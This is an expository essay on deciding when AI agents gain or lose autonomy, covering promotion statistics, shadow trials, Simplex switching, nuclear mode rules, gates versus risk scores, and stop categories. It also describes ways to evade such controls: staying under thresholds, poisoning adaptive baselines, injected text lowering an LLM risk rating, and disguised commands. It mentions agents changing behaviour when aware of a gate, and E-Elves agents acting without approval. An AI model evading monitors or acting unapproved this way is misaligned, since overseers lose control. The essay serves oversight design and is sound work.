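A record with some failures can still support a promotion if it covers more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of trials needed to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a software controller's failure rate is at most 5 per cent: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The utility's rule for restoring reversible-action mode, no more than one rejection in fifty proposals, is weaker than it looks because an agent that passes with one rejection could still have a true error rate of about 9 per cent.

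### When a clean record misleads

The arithmetic treats the runs as independent samples of the work the agent will do next. But the eleven isolations that the utility's agent made after one faulty software update were in effect a single trial, and would have counted as only one success if the computers had really been infected. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise warns against counting the pages of a single bank statement as separate tests.

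The runs may also be easier than the work at the next level. Three hundred correct isolations of office computers are little evidence that the agent can tell a field engineer from an intruder. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to the current situation. Tests of a trading agent in calm markets may be valid but not apply in a crash. Promotion itself changes the situation, because it removes the reviewer. Taneja and Weber observe that the record measures how the agent performs under review, while the organisation needs to know how it will perform without review. They know of no way to infer this from the record alone.

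Rare cases cause a different problem. If storms produce one alert in a thousand and the agent mishandles every one of them, it still has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A much longer record might establish that the agent fails only 0.1 per cent of the time, but that average would not reassure the utility if all the failures came during storms, when the engineers most need their accounts. The utility would do better to test storms deliberately and calculate a separate bound for them. Even deliberate testing cannot realistically provide enough evidence for the worst outcomes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a claim of one failure in a billion needs about three billion clean runs. Taneja and Weber exclude 13 of their 33 classes of action from promotion, including deleting repositories and changing access rights, because these actions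 remain irreversible however good the agent's record is.

Small failure rates also add up. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one failure. An organisation that can tolerate one failure a year should use that limit and the number of actions it expects to calculate the highest failure rate it can accept.

Repeating even a well-chosen test can undermine it. An agent that is wrong in one proposal out of twenty has a 28 per cent chance of passing the utility's one-in-fifty test. If the utility retests it on the next fifty proposals after each failure, its chance of passing within four attempts is 73 per cent. A counter that returns to zero after each rejection has the same flaw. Taneja and Weber require 59 consecutive approvals where the tolerable failure rate is 5 per cent, and calculate that an agent failing at exactly that rate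 would still pass eventually, after 392 approvals on average. An agent that failed twice as often would also pass, after about 5,000. The 95 per cent confidence applies to one run of 59 chosen in advance, not to the first clean run in an open-ended series.

An organisation can correct for this by limiting the number of attempts and dividing the permitted error among them. With five attempts, each would need 459 clean runs instead of 299 to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The organisation can also use bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, these bounds increase the number of runs needed by only a small factor.

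An attacker who waits is harder to correct for, because an intruder already inside the network may do nothing while the agent builds up its clean record, then plant false evidence once the agent can cut off a control room. Every run in the record took place without an attack, so the record measures only how often the agent fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. A thousand more such runs would not show how often it fails under attack. The utility would need separate trials in which skilled testers try to mislead the agent, and it would have to repeat them as attack methods change.

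Promotion by class of action also gives attackers an opening, because an agent promoted to run ordinary commands may be able to run a dangerous one in disguise. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in equivalent forms and tested how well their gate recognised them. It recognised 52 per cent on average across eight techniques, but none when they split the download and the running of a program into separate commands.

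Attackers can also try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose the agent fails all ten test runs at each of four steps, and the evaluator wants to claim that its chance of completing the whole task is below 1 per cent. These results support that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The calculation assumes that the chance of success at each step never rises above what it was in the test. An intruder trying to lead the utility's agent through a chain of mistakes would break that assumption by learning from each failure.

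An agent may also behave differently when it sees signs that someone is assessing it. In *agent-risk* (2026), for example, agents told about a gate abandoned tasks more often than expected from earlier logs.

### Shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, the system receives live data and makes decisions, but other software records them instead of carrying them out. Unlike in advisory mode, staff do not use the system's answers. An agent cannot build up a record of unsupervised actions before it has permission to take them, but shadow operation can show what it would have done. Had the utility run its agent in shadow through an earlier storm, the log would have shown forty wrongful revocations, and every engineer would have stayed connected.

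*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) describes a simple version, in which a person decides each task without seeing the AI system's decision and the organisation then compares the two. The system's score is the proportion of tasks on which they agree, and a system that scores below the target goes back for redesign. Blinding matters because a person who has seen the system's answer may just adopt it. But agreement is a poor substitute for correctness. The system scores a success when the same forged evidence fools both it and the person, and a failure when it detects a forgery that the person missed.

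Medical researchers have more experience with this method, which they call "silent trials", and the same weakness has appeared in their work. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 relevant articles published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was true of the patients. An equivalent check for the utility would be to examine each computer the agent would have isolated and determine whether it was infected.

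Where no one can check the truth directly, an organisation can estimate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a score for systems that control networks:

Δ = *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*shadow) − *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*actual)

Here *s* is the state of the network, *a*shadow is the action the shadow system proposed, *a*actual is the action the existing controller took, and *Ĉ* is a model that predicts the cost of an action. A positive Δ means the shadow system's choice looks riskier. The advice is to continue shadow operation until the score is stable across different traffic conditions and link failures. Stability alone shouldn't be enough, since a stable score can still be positive. If *Ĉ* underestimates the cost of cutting off a control room, the score will too.

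Shadow operation is good at finding practical faults. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it can measure accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, delays and compatibility with the hospital's data. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, adds that it can reveal fragile connections between systems, false escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone.

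A log cannot show what would have happened if the agent had acted. If the agent had isolated a computer, the intruder would have moved elsewhere, but the log records only what the intruder did when nobody interfered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, notes that tests on recorded data miss both the changes that a system's own actions cause and the way its errors accumulate. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down, but who keeps walking in a replay based on what really happened. The log is therefore more reliable for evaluating a single decision than a sequence of decisions.

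Shadow operation also does not show how people will behave once the agent acts, or whether they can stop it in time and undo what it has done. Testing this requires a live trial within a very small operating envelope, perhaps a dozen office computers during the day shift. Some actions are too rare for either method to gather enough evidence quickly. If the utility faces ten high-impact decisions a month, it will take about two and a half years to reach 299, and a new model may arrive before then, making it doubtful that the old record still applies.

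### Should a person or a rule decide?

A bound on the failure rate doesn't settle whether that rate is acceptable. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in organisations, requires that a deployment be technically supported, permitted under law and policy, and covered by an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't establish the others. On this view, someone has to grant the autonomy and answer for that decision, which a formula cannot do. A supervisor may also know of something missing from the record, such as an attack on a neighbouring utility last week.

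People under pressure also tend to give an agent more autonomy too readily. The utility's supervisor moved the agent to high-impact mode during an intrusion, when extra help was most tempting and careful review was least likely. Fatigue has a similar effect. Taneja and Weber, who studied add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, cite its developers, who acknowledge that users switch on unattended mode once approval requests arrive faster than they can read them. This gives the agent full autonomy without any evidence to support the change.

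*Soei* (2026) proposes using a rule to decide which of five levels of autonomy a coding agent gets, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent gains a level for a class of tasks when its results on a reference set of tests meet a threshold, and loses it automatically when they fall short. The rule applies the same standard every time, whereas a human reviewer may be less careful when tired. But any weakness in the test record makes the decision less reliable, and an intruder who learns the threshold can aim to meet it.

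*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suggests certificates that would govern how autonomously an agent behaves. If an outside body issued them, its assessors would not face the pressure that the night supervisor does, but would know less about the utility's network.

An organisation can require both a supervisor's approval and a numerical rule, because the arguments for each are about who should be able to refuse. Weber and Taneja's formula joins its conditions with "and", so the supervisor can refuse an agent that has met every numerical test but cannot promote one that has not. The drawback is that in a real emergency the supervisor cannot use an agent without a record, however badly the utility needs it. That restriction seems worthwhile for actions that staff cannot quickly undo. The supervisor's signature will mean more if the form states the permitted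 error rate, so that the supervisor personally accepts up to one wrong isolation in every hundred.

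## Should mode changes follow fixed rules or adapt to conditions?

An organisation can take days to decide on a promotion, but many other mode changes have to happen within seconds, so a program has to decide them. The program can follow a *fixed rule*, which lists in advance the events and thresholds that change the mode, or an *adaptive rule*, which estimates the current risk from incoming data and adjusts the thresholds or the response to match. Under the utility's fixed rule, its agent loses reversible-action mode after more than three reversals in its last twenty isolations, whatever the conditions. An adaptive version might allow five reversals on a quiet weekday but only one while the field engineers are out because of a storm.

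### The best case for each side

A reviewer can check a fixed rule completely. If the utility has four modes and twelve types of event, its transition table has 48 entries. An engineer can read every one, and a program can prove that no sequence of events takes the agent to high-impact mode without a supervisor's approval. An adaptive rule that reads ten signals at ten levels each has ten billion possible inputs, so testers can only sample them. Auditors can also check a log against a fixed table, as in Kang and colleagues' scheme, and staff can learn the table, which helps because people easily lose track of automatic mode changes. A fixed rule is also harder to argue with in a crisis. The same point arises in the dispute over whether AI developers should commit in advance to pausing at set thresholds.

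One argument for adaptive rules is that nobody can list every condition beforehand, such as the migration behind Kang and colleagues' false ransomware alarm. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that an agent's permissions can become wrong even when the agent hasn't changed, for example because a security control has failed or the environment no longer matches the conditions in which the agent was tested. Fixed permissions respond to such changes only if someone has already written a rule for them. Adaptive rules can also avoid needless stops by taking into account other evidence for or against an alarm.

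The main argument for fixed rules is that everyone can predict their effect, and the argument for adaptive rules is that they will do the right thing more often. Both can be true, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that in one hour out of every 1,000, the utility's agent would do serious harm if left alone. An alarm catches 99 per cent of those hours, but it also goes off in 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 hours, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 harmful hours and goes off in 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. Most alarms are false, even though the alarm is accurate, because harmless hours are so much more common.

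Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *M* the cost of a harm that nobody prevents, and *c* the cost of responding when there was no danger. Responding is worthwhile if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which gives *p* > *c* / (*M* + *c*)

Suppose a missed harm costs $1 million, a needless full stop costs $200,000, and a needless drop to advisory mode costs $20,000. A full stop is then justified only when the alarm has more than a 16.7 per cent chance of being real, while a drop to advisory mode is justified above about 2 per cent. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real therefore justifies the drop but not the stop.

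| Response to every alarm | Cost of needless responses | Cost of harms that still happen | Total over 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $0 | $100.0m | $100.0m |
| Stop the agent | $199.8m | $1.0m | $200.8m |
| Drop to advisory mode | $20.0m | $1.0m | $21.0m |

Stopping the agent at every alarm would cost twice as much as having no alarm at all.

The example assumes that the drop and the stop both prevent the harm completely. This is reasonable if the harm would come from the agent's own actions, since an agent in advisory mode cannot take any. It is less reasonable if staff carry out the agent's bad advice, but the drop is still worthwhile if it prevents at least about a fifth of the harms. The example leaves out harm by intruders the agent would have contained, which the drop could make worse.

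The result for the stop also depends heavily on how common harmful hours are. If they were slightly more than twice as common, at one in 490, the same alarm would justify a stop. During a known intrusion, when perhaps one hour in 50 is harmful, 67 per cent of alarms would be real and the utility should clearly stop the agent. Few organisations could estimate the rate of harmful hours to within a factor of two, and it changes with the weather and the news. This is the strongest numerical argument for adapting to conditions. The drop to advisory mode, however, is justified at any rate above about one hour in 5,000. A reversible response that causes little disruption can therefore follow a fixed rule with little risk of error, while a more disruptive one needs better evidence about current conditions.

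Part of that evidence can come from a second alarm. If a different detector with the same accuracy also goes off, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the probability that the danger is real rises from 9 to 91 per cent. The utility could write a two-step fixed rule that drops the agent to advisory mode on one alarm and considers a stop on two. Kang and colleagues' advice to require two independent signs of ransomware follows the same logic. Independence is hard to secure, though, because a storm that sends forty engineers to new locations would set off any detector that reads login records.

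### Hysteresis and minimum time in a mode

A rule with one threshold can change the mode far too often. Suppose a monitor scores the agent's reliability every minute, and the agent is in reversible-action mode whenever the score is above 0.5. If the score hovers around 0.5, with each reading equally likely to fall on either side, the mode will change about 30 times an hour. Analysts would not know from one minute to the next whether the agent was about to act, and the agent would start isolations without being able to finish the follow-up work.

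Hysteresis reduces this by using two thresholds, so that the agent loses the mode below 0.4 and regains it only above 0.6. If one reading in ten falls below 0.4 and one in ten above 0.6, the mode changes about six times an hour. A *minimum time in a mode* reduces this further. If the agent must also spend at least 30 minutes in advisory mode after each demotion, the mode changes about 2.4 times an hour. But the agent then spends 80 per cent of its time in advisory mode instead of half, although its reliability is the same.

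Only the return to greater autonomy should have to wait. A rule that kept the agent in high-impact mode for half an hour before anyone could demote it would defeat the purpose. Weak evidence is arguably an exception. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* would let an organisation wait for a minor anomaly to persist, or for other evidence to confirm it, before reducing an agent's authority. The cost example supports waiting if the delay is short, because most single alarms are false. A single severe and credible observation can still justify acting immediately.

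### Switching while recovery is still possible

An alarm threshold does not show how much time remains. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), addresses this. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's research group, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time. A simple, verified controller takes over when the complex one is about to create a danger.

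Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. An engineer has a slow program she has proved correct and a fast one she cannot verify. She lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker then makes one pass through the result to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty, and usually arrives quickly.

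An aircraft's computer cannot check a steering command in this way, because there may be no test for whether the command is correct. It can, however, check whether the aircraft would still be in a condition that the simple controller could handle. Sha's design rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives other commands the benefit of the doubt. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call the set of conditions from which the simple controller guarantees recovery the *recoverable region*. If *R* is this region and the decision module checks the system every Δ seconds, the complex controller may keep control only if

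every state that the system could reach in the next Δ seconds is in *R*

If the module waited until the system had left *R*, the simple controller could no longer guarantee recovery. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers had understood for more than 25 years. The aircraft should always fly within limits that the secondary controller can handle.

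The utility could apply the same test to its agent. Suppose staff can restore three accounts a minute, and every engineer who loses access can safely wait five minutes. Staff can then restore up to 15 accounts in time. The agent can revoke 20 accounts a minute, which is five between checks if a controller checks every 15 seconds. The controller must therefore take over at the first check that finds more than ten accounts revoked. If the agent works at full speed, this happens after 45 seconds, when it has revoked 15 accounts and staff can still restore them all in time. In the storm, the supervisor acted after 90 seconds, when the agent had revoked 30.

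Simplex uses a fixed switching rule that lets the agent act freely when there is plenty of room for recovery and restricts it more as that room shrinks. An engineer can still verify the rule in advance. This combination makes Simplex the most attractive of the fixed designs, provided that the organisation can work out the recoverable region.

That condition is hard to meet. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, note that the original design requires people to trust both the simple controller and the module that decides when to switch, and they explore checks during operation as a way to relax this requirement. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the recoverable region calculated for the healthy system no longer applies. Network defence has a more basic difficulty, because engineers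 have no equations for what an intruder will do while staff restore accounts, as they do for an aircraft's motion. The utility can calculate how fast it can undo its own agent's work, as in the storm, and should not claim more than that.

Simplex also gives a reason to be cautious about using a second AI model as the safeguard. According to Foo's summary of Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, building a system from several different components can make it either more or less reliable. Having a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions by itself matters more than having different components.

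### Nuclear plants: a fixed rule that became more flexible

US nuclear power plants have used numbered operating modes and timed transitions for decades. *Westinghouse STS* (NUREG-1431), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model rulebook for plants built by Westinghouse, defines six modes by physical measurements, so nobody has to judge which mode a reactor is in. The measurements include *k*eff, the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away when *k*eff is below 1.

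| Mode | Name | Main condition | Deadline in a required shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | *k*eff at least 0.99, power above 5% | |
| 2 | Startup | *k*eff at least 0.99, power 5% or less | |
| 3 | Hot standby | *k*eff below 0.99, typically 350°F or more | 7 hours |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | *k*eff below 0.99, typically 200–350°F | 13 hours |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | *k*eff below 0.99, typically 200°F or less | 37 hours |
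| 6 | Refuelling | Bolts on the reactor vessel's head loosened | |

The deadlines come from limiting condition for operation 3.0.3. A limiting condition sets the minimum that must be working for safe operation, such as a number of emergency cooling pumps. If a plant falls below that minimum and the rules provide no other remedy, operators must begin a shutdown within one hour and reach the later modes on schedule. They may cancel the shutdown if they complete the repair.

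Condition 3.0.4 governs moves in the other direction. A plant that does not meet a limiting condition may only enter a mode where that condition applies if the rules already allow it to operate there indefinitely, if the individual specification grants an exception, or if staff assess the risk, find it acceptable and take any measures needed to manage it. These restrictions may not prevent a mode change that is part of a shutdown. Like the rule on minimum times, Condition 3.0.4 therefore restricts only moves up.

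The nuclear industry has argued for years that the fixed shutdown schedule is a source of risk. *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021) presents an industry task force's proposal to amend condition 3.0.3. The current rule starts the shutdown schedule within an hour, regardless of how serious the problem is. Most of the equipment it covers is on standby, so a fault does not disturb a steadily running reactor, whereas a rapid shutdown uses a great deal of equipment and puts operators under time pressure. Mann also quotes the regulator's enforcement guidance, which describes full operation and cold shutdown as the two safest modes and the transitions between them as a possible source of added risk.

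The proposal reports 52 immediate shutdowns required by the rules in about 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every 19 years per reactor. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under condition 3.0.3, which suggests that they could often repair the fault in the time available. The task force wanted to allow up to 24 hours before a shutdown begins, provided the problem was unplanned and staff assessed and managed the risk. It would have kept an unconditional shutdown for the loss of electrical distribution, the only listed fault that affects normal running.

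This was a proposal, and the figures come from people who wanted the change. A meeting summary from the NRC shows that the replacement is hard to write. The participants discussed how to treat faults that are obviously minor but that a plant's numerical risk model leaves out, such as the failure of every leak monitor. A rule based on assessed risk is only as good as the assessment, and somebody has to decide how to handle the faults the model omits.

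Other relaxations have gone further. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-597* (2024) covers removing startup mode, an intermediate step, from the shutdown schedule for boiling-water reactors. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Change in Technical Specifications End States* sought to let many required shutdowns at another group of plants end in hot shutdown instead of cold shutdown. In each case, people added flexibility to a fixed framework after long experience and kept an outer time limit. This precedent supports an organisation starting with a strict table and loosening particular entries as it learns. It gives weaker support for letting a program loosen entries by itself. The comparison is also limited because no intruder was trying to exploit the reactor rules.

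### China's circuit breaker: a threshold that people could see coming

Markets are a test of what happens when people know a fixed threshold and have reason to act before it takes effect. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January, its first trading day, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. The authorities suspended it that evening.

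*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker can bring about what it is meant to prevent. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their holdings once the market closes, so they sell beforehand, and the price moves towards what more pessimistic investors think the shares are worth. The circuit breaker makes prices lower and more volatile, and the chance of reaching the threshold rises as the price approaches it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

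A model cannot show how much of the fall in January 2016 the rule caused, since investors had other reasons to sell. The close spacing of the thresholds probably also contributed, because once trading resumed after the pause, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market. US exchanges use more widely spaced thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, and in March 2020 prices hit the first on four days but never reached the second. The January 2016 episode is therefore at least as much evidence against badly spaced thresholds as against fixed rules in general.

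People who work with an AI agent may also change their behavior in response to its thresholds. An analyst who knows that a fourth reversal will demote the utility's agent during a busy shift may leave a healthy computer disconnected until the count goes down. A fixed rule can therefore distort the measurement it depends on, making the agent look more reliable than it is.

### The E-Elves: when one handover is not enough

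The Electric Elves (E-Elves) were software agents that managed the diaries of a group of researchers at the University of Southern California. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe how an early version went wrong. Each agent learned from its user's past choices when to reschedule a meeting on its own and when to ask. It handed the decision over only once, and if the user did not reply within a time limit, the agent acted on its own.

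One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after its user failed to answer. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The learned rule supported each small delay but did not account for the people waiting.

The researchers replaced the single handover with a planned sequence. An agent could ask its user, postpone the meeting briefly to gain time, ask again, and make the decision itself only when the harm to the others from further waiting would outweigh the benefit of the user's better judgement. The agent chose the sequence using a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for comparing the expected losses from courses of action whose results are uncertain. Here the main uncertainty was whether and when the user would reply.

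Transition rules for security work should cover unanswered requests, which are ordinary events. The final step of the E-Elves' sequence is less suitable here because the consequences of a mistake are more serious than a wrongly cancelled meeting. If an agent regained the power to cut off a control room when the analyst did not answer, an intruder would benefit from keeping the analyst busy.

### Attacks on the transition rule

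An intruder who knows a fixed threshold can stay below it. The utility's rule allows three reversals in twenty isolations, so an intruder who can make healthy computers look infected could cause three wrongful isolations in every twenty indefinitely without the agent losing its mode. Keeping the threshold secret helps a little, but an intruder inside the network may be able to read it in the controller's settings or learn it by trial and error.

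The attacker can also trigger demotions deliberately, and the protections against rapid mode switching make this easier. If the agent must stay in advisory mode for at least 30 minutes after each demotion, a burst of false evidence about every 40 minutes could keep it there for most of an attack. The utility therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the agent's mode, such as a short list of scripted isolations that an analyst can start with one command.

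An adaptive rule removes the fixed target, but an intruder can instead manipulate the data the rule learns from. Suppose an alarm goes off when logins from new locations exceed twice their usual daily number, and each day the controller updates the usual number by adding nine-tenths of the old value to one-tenth of the latest count. If the usual number starts at ten, the alarm first goes off above 20 logins. An intruder who generates 1.9 times the usual number every day never sets it off, and the usual number grows by 9 per cent a day. After 30 days, the alarm goes off only above about 265 logins. If the utility adds a fixed ceiling of 40 logins, the same intruder sets off the alarm after about eight days.

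A language model that scores the danger of an action can be manipulated through the text it reads. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a research system in which a model rated each action from 0 to 10 and a program held any action rated 3 or more until a person had decided whether to allow it. When the system's developers inserted a fake message that appeared to come from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3, so the action would have gone ahead without review. The threshold was fixed and correctly enforced, but the rating was vulnerable because an intruder could write some of the evidence for it.

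Forged evidence is most useful to an attacker when it can increase the agent's authority. This suggests that an organisation should require evidence an outsider cannot easily produce before increasing authority, but let weak or easily forged signals reduce it. Intruders will sometimes exploit this by forging signals that reduce the agent's authority, and the organisation would have to accept that risk.

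### Letting evidence reduce authority but not waive a check

Zabolotnii turns this asymmetry into a general rule. Before each consequential action, the agent has to pass a set of mandatory checks, or gates. They cover such matters as whether the information is fresh and traceable, whether the component doing the work is approved for the task, and whether a qualified reviewer can respond in time. Each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or "unknown". The agent may act only if

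[the policy selects "act"] ∧ [*g*₁ = 1] ∧ [*g*₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [*g*ₙ = 1]

An unknown result blocks the action, just as a failure does. A low confidence score can reduce the agent's autonomy, send it back to check its information or bring in a person, but no score, however high, lets it skip a gate. If a required reviewer does not respond by the deadline, the agent defers the action or stops. Unlike the E-Elves, it never treats silence as approval.

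The alternative that Zabolotnii criticises is a single risk score. It adds up several danger signals *m*ᵢ, each multiplied by a weight *w*ᵢ, and lets the agent act if

*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ < *τ*score

where *τ*score is the threshold for refusal. An introductory example in one vendor's documentation uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, so it gets through. Since even the largest weight is below the threshold, no single danger can ever block a message, however certain it is.

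The two designs can nevertheless behave identically. Suppose each signal is either 0 or 1, both designs read the same signals, and each signal sometimes occurs alone. Zabolotnii proves that they then make the same decision in every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At or below that level, any one signal is enough for a refusal, as the gates require. With a higher threshold, the signal with the smallest weight can occur alone without causing a refusal. The dispute is therefore more about whether good results in one area may make up for a failure in another than about the use of scores.

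Zabolotnii tested the designs on 87 improper and 87 proper changes that an AI coding agent might propose to files. Of the improper changes, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent to a person.

| Rule | Improper changes admitted, first run | After repairs to the detectors | Proper changes refused, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 7 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 2 of 87 |
| Score with the vendor's settings | 80 of 87 | 80 of 87 | 0 of 87 |
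| Score with the best settings, chosen afterwards | 7 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 2 of 87 |

Zabolotnii repaired the detectors using the same cases that had exposed their gaps, so the zeros are not evidence of safety. A fairer test used 124 new cases, which a model from another company wrote without seeing the gates. The gates and the well-tuned score each admitted 35 of 79 improper changes. Of the 62 that the detectors were supposed to catch, the gates admitted 16, or about a quarter. Neither rule can respond to a danger that every detector misses, and for this agent, better detectors would have improved safety more than a better way of combining them.

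A further test compared the gates with a separately written program that kept equally full records of versions, approvals and deadlines. Over 72 attempted actions, both made the decisions that two AI judges considered correct, so the gates showed no advantage over another careful implementation of the same policy. Remembering earlier events did help in 18 scripted sequences. The full design handled all 18 as specified, while a version that looked only at the current state handled 12 and one that accepted out-of-date approvals handled 13. All these tests used artificial cases, and Zabolotnii does not claim that they show safety in practice.

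*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* allows more adaptation. It maintains a set of limits, rather than deciding on each action separately, and recalculates them when relevant evidence changes. A person sets a ceiling that the recalculated limits cannot exceed. In a test with a simulated trading agent, the ceiling was $30,000 an order and the current policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000. When the researcher switched the market to an unfamiliar state, the agent's test results were still genuine but no longer applied. The program therefore withdrew live trading and let the agent only propose practice orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the program restored the earlier limits.

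The program also numbers each version of the limits. If the limits change after someone approves an order but before it goes out, the gateway rejects the order because it was approved under an old version. In the test, the gateway rejected one such order before it reached the simulated broker. Changing the dashboard's colour theme, which was irrelevant to the order, had no effect.

The two schemes differ most clearly in what happens when evidence fails. Zabolotnii's gates block the action regardless of other conditions, while continuous authorisation leaves the outcome to the organisation's policy. In the trading test, the same loss of evidence led to live orders being withdrawn under a cautious policy, but a more tolerant policy kept them and lowered the limit to $5,000. This flexibility may suit a trading firm that can put a price on its losses. It suits the utility's agent less well, because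 a tolerant policy would still let the agent revoke engineers' credentials in a storm, when its earlier tests no longer apply.

Automatic restoration deserves more suspicion than automatic reduction. In the trading test, the program received the market's state as an input, so the test did not show whether the program could detect a change or whether someone could fake a return to normal. The market also changed and recovered only once, so the test could not show whether the limits would keep switching back and forth in a market close to the boundary. An organisation could keep automatic reductions but require a minimum wait and a supervisor's signature for each restoration.

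Neither study measured the harm that refusals do in a working organisation. Zabolotnii acknowledges that a system that fails closed can cause delays, downtime and denied service. The gates refused two proper changes out of 87, but that is weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. The utility could measure this itself by recording every demotion and checking afterwards whether the danger was real, then enter its own figures in the cost calculation. If a needless demotion turned out to cost $150,000 instead of $20,000, the threshold would rise to 13 per cent, and a single alarm would no longer justify even a drop to advisory mode.

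## What should a stop do?

In the cost example, a needless full stop was ten times as expensive as a needless drop to advisory mode. The real cost of a stop, and the harm it prevents, depend on what happens once somebody orders it. The utility's controller could respond to a stop order in at least six ways:

| Response | What the controller does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Rejects the agent's commands but keeps its session and credentials | The agent can act again at once if the controller fails |
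| Refuse new actions | Accepts no new commands but carries out those already accepted | A backlog continues to take effect |
| Finish the step, then halt | Lets the agent complete the operation in hand | A faulty agent gets extra time |
| Cut credentials or power | Revokes the agent's access or switches off its machine | An operation stays half done |
| Roll back | Reverses the agent's recent actions | Correct actions are lost along with the wrong ones |
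| Hand over | Passes the work to staff or a simpler program | Nobody does the work until the backup is ready |

An organisation can combine these, for example by cutting the agent's credentials and then handing over to an analyst. A pause is a stop state only if it lasts until an authorised person ends it, so a pause that ends automatically after ten minutes does not qualify.

### The three stop categories for machines

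The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the machine's power. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, explains them in a guide to industrial robots. For the utility's agent, credentials are the equivalent of power, because the agent cannot change anything without them.

| Category | What the machine does | Equivalent for the utility's agent |
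|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its motors immediately | The controller revokes the agent's credentials immediately, even in mid-operation |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then loses power once it is still | The agent completes the operation in hand, then the controller revokes its credentials |
| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps the power on | The agent halts and keeps its credentials, but the controller rejects its commands |

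The robot maker Universal Robots uses category 0 when a robot detects a fault or exceeds a safety limit, category 1 for an emergency stop, and category 2 for a protective stop, in which the arm holds its position.

DGUV warns that Category 0 stops wear out the brakes and eventually make the robot less safe, even though this category looks the safest. Category 1 is gentler but depends on electronics not normally designed for safety functions. If they fail at the moment of the stop, the arm may keep moving or even speed up. The robot therefore needs a reliable timer that cuts the power after a set period, whatever the electronics are doing. Category 2 is acceptable for safety only with additional measures, such as a monitor that checks that the robot is standing still.

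The same precautions suit the agent. If switching a control room to its spare computer takes 12 seconds, the controller in a category 1 stop could allow 15 seconds and then revoke the agent's credentials, whether or not the switch is complete. The agent could take five actions in that time, so the controller should accept only the commands that the switch requires. If the utility suspects that an intruder is directing the agent, it should not trust even those commands, and should instead use a category 0 stop and have an operator complete the switch. In a category 2 stop, a separate monitor should watch the network devices for any change made with the agent's credentials and revoke them if it finds one.

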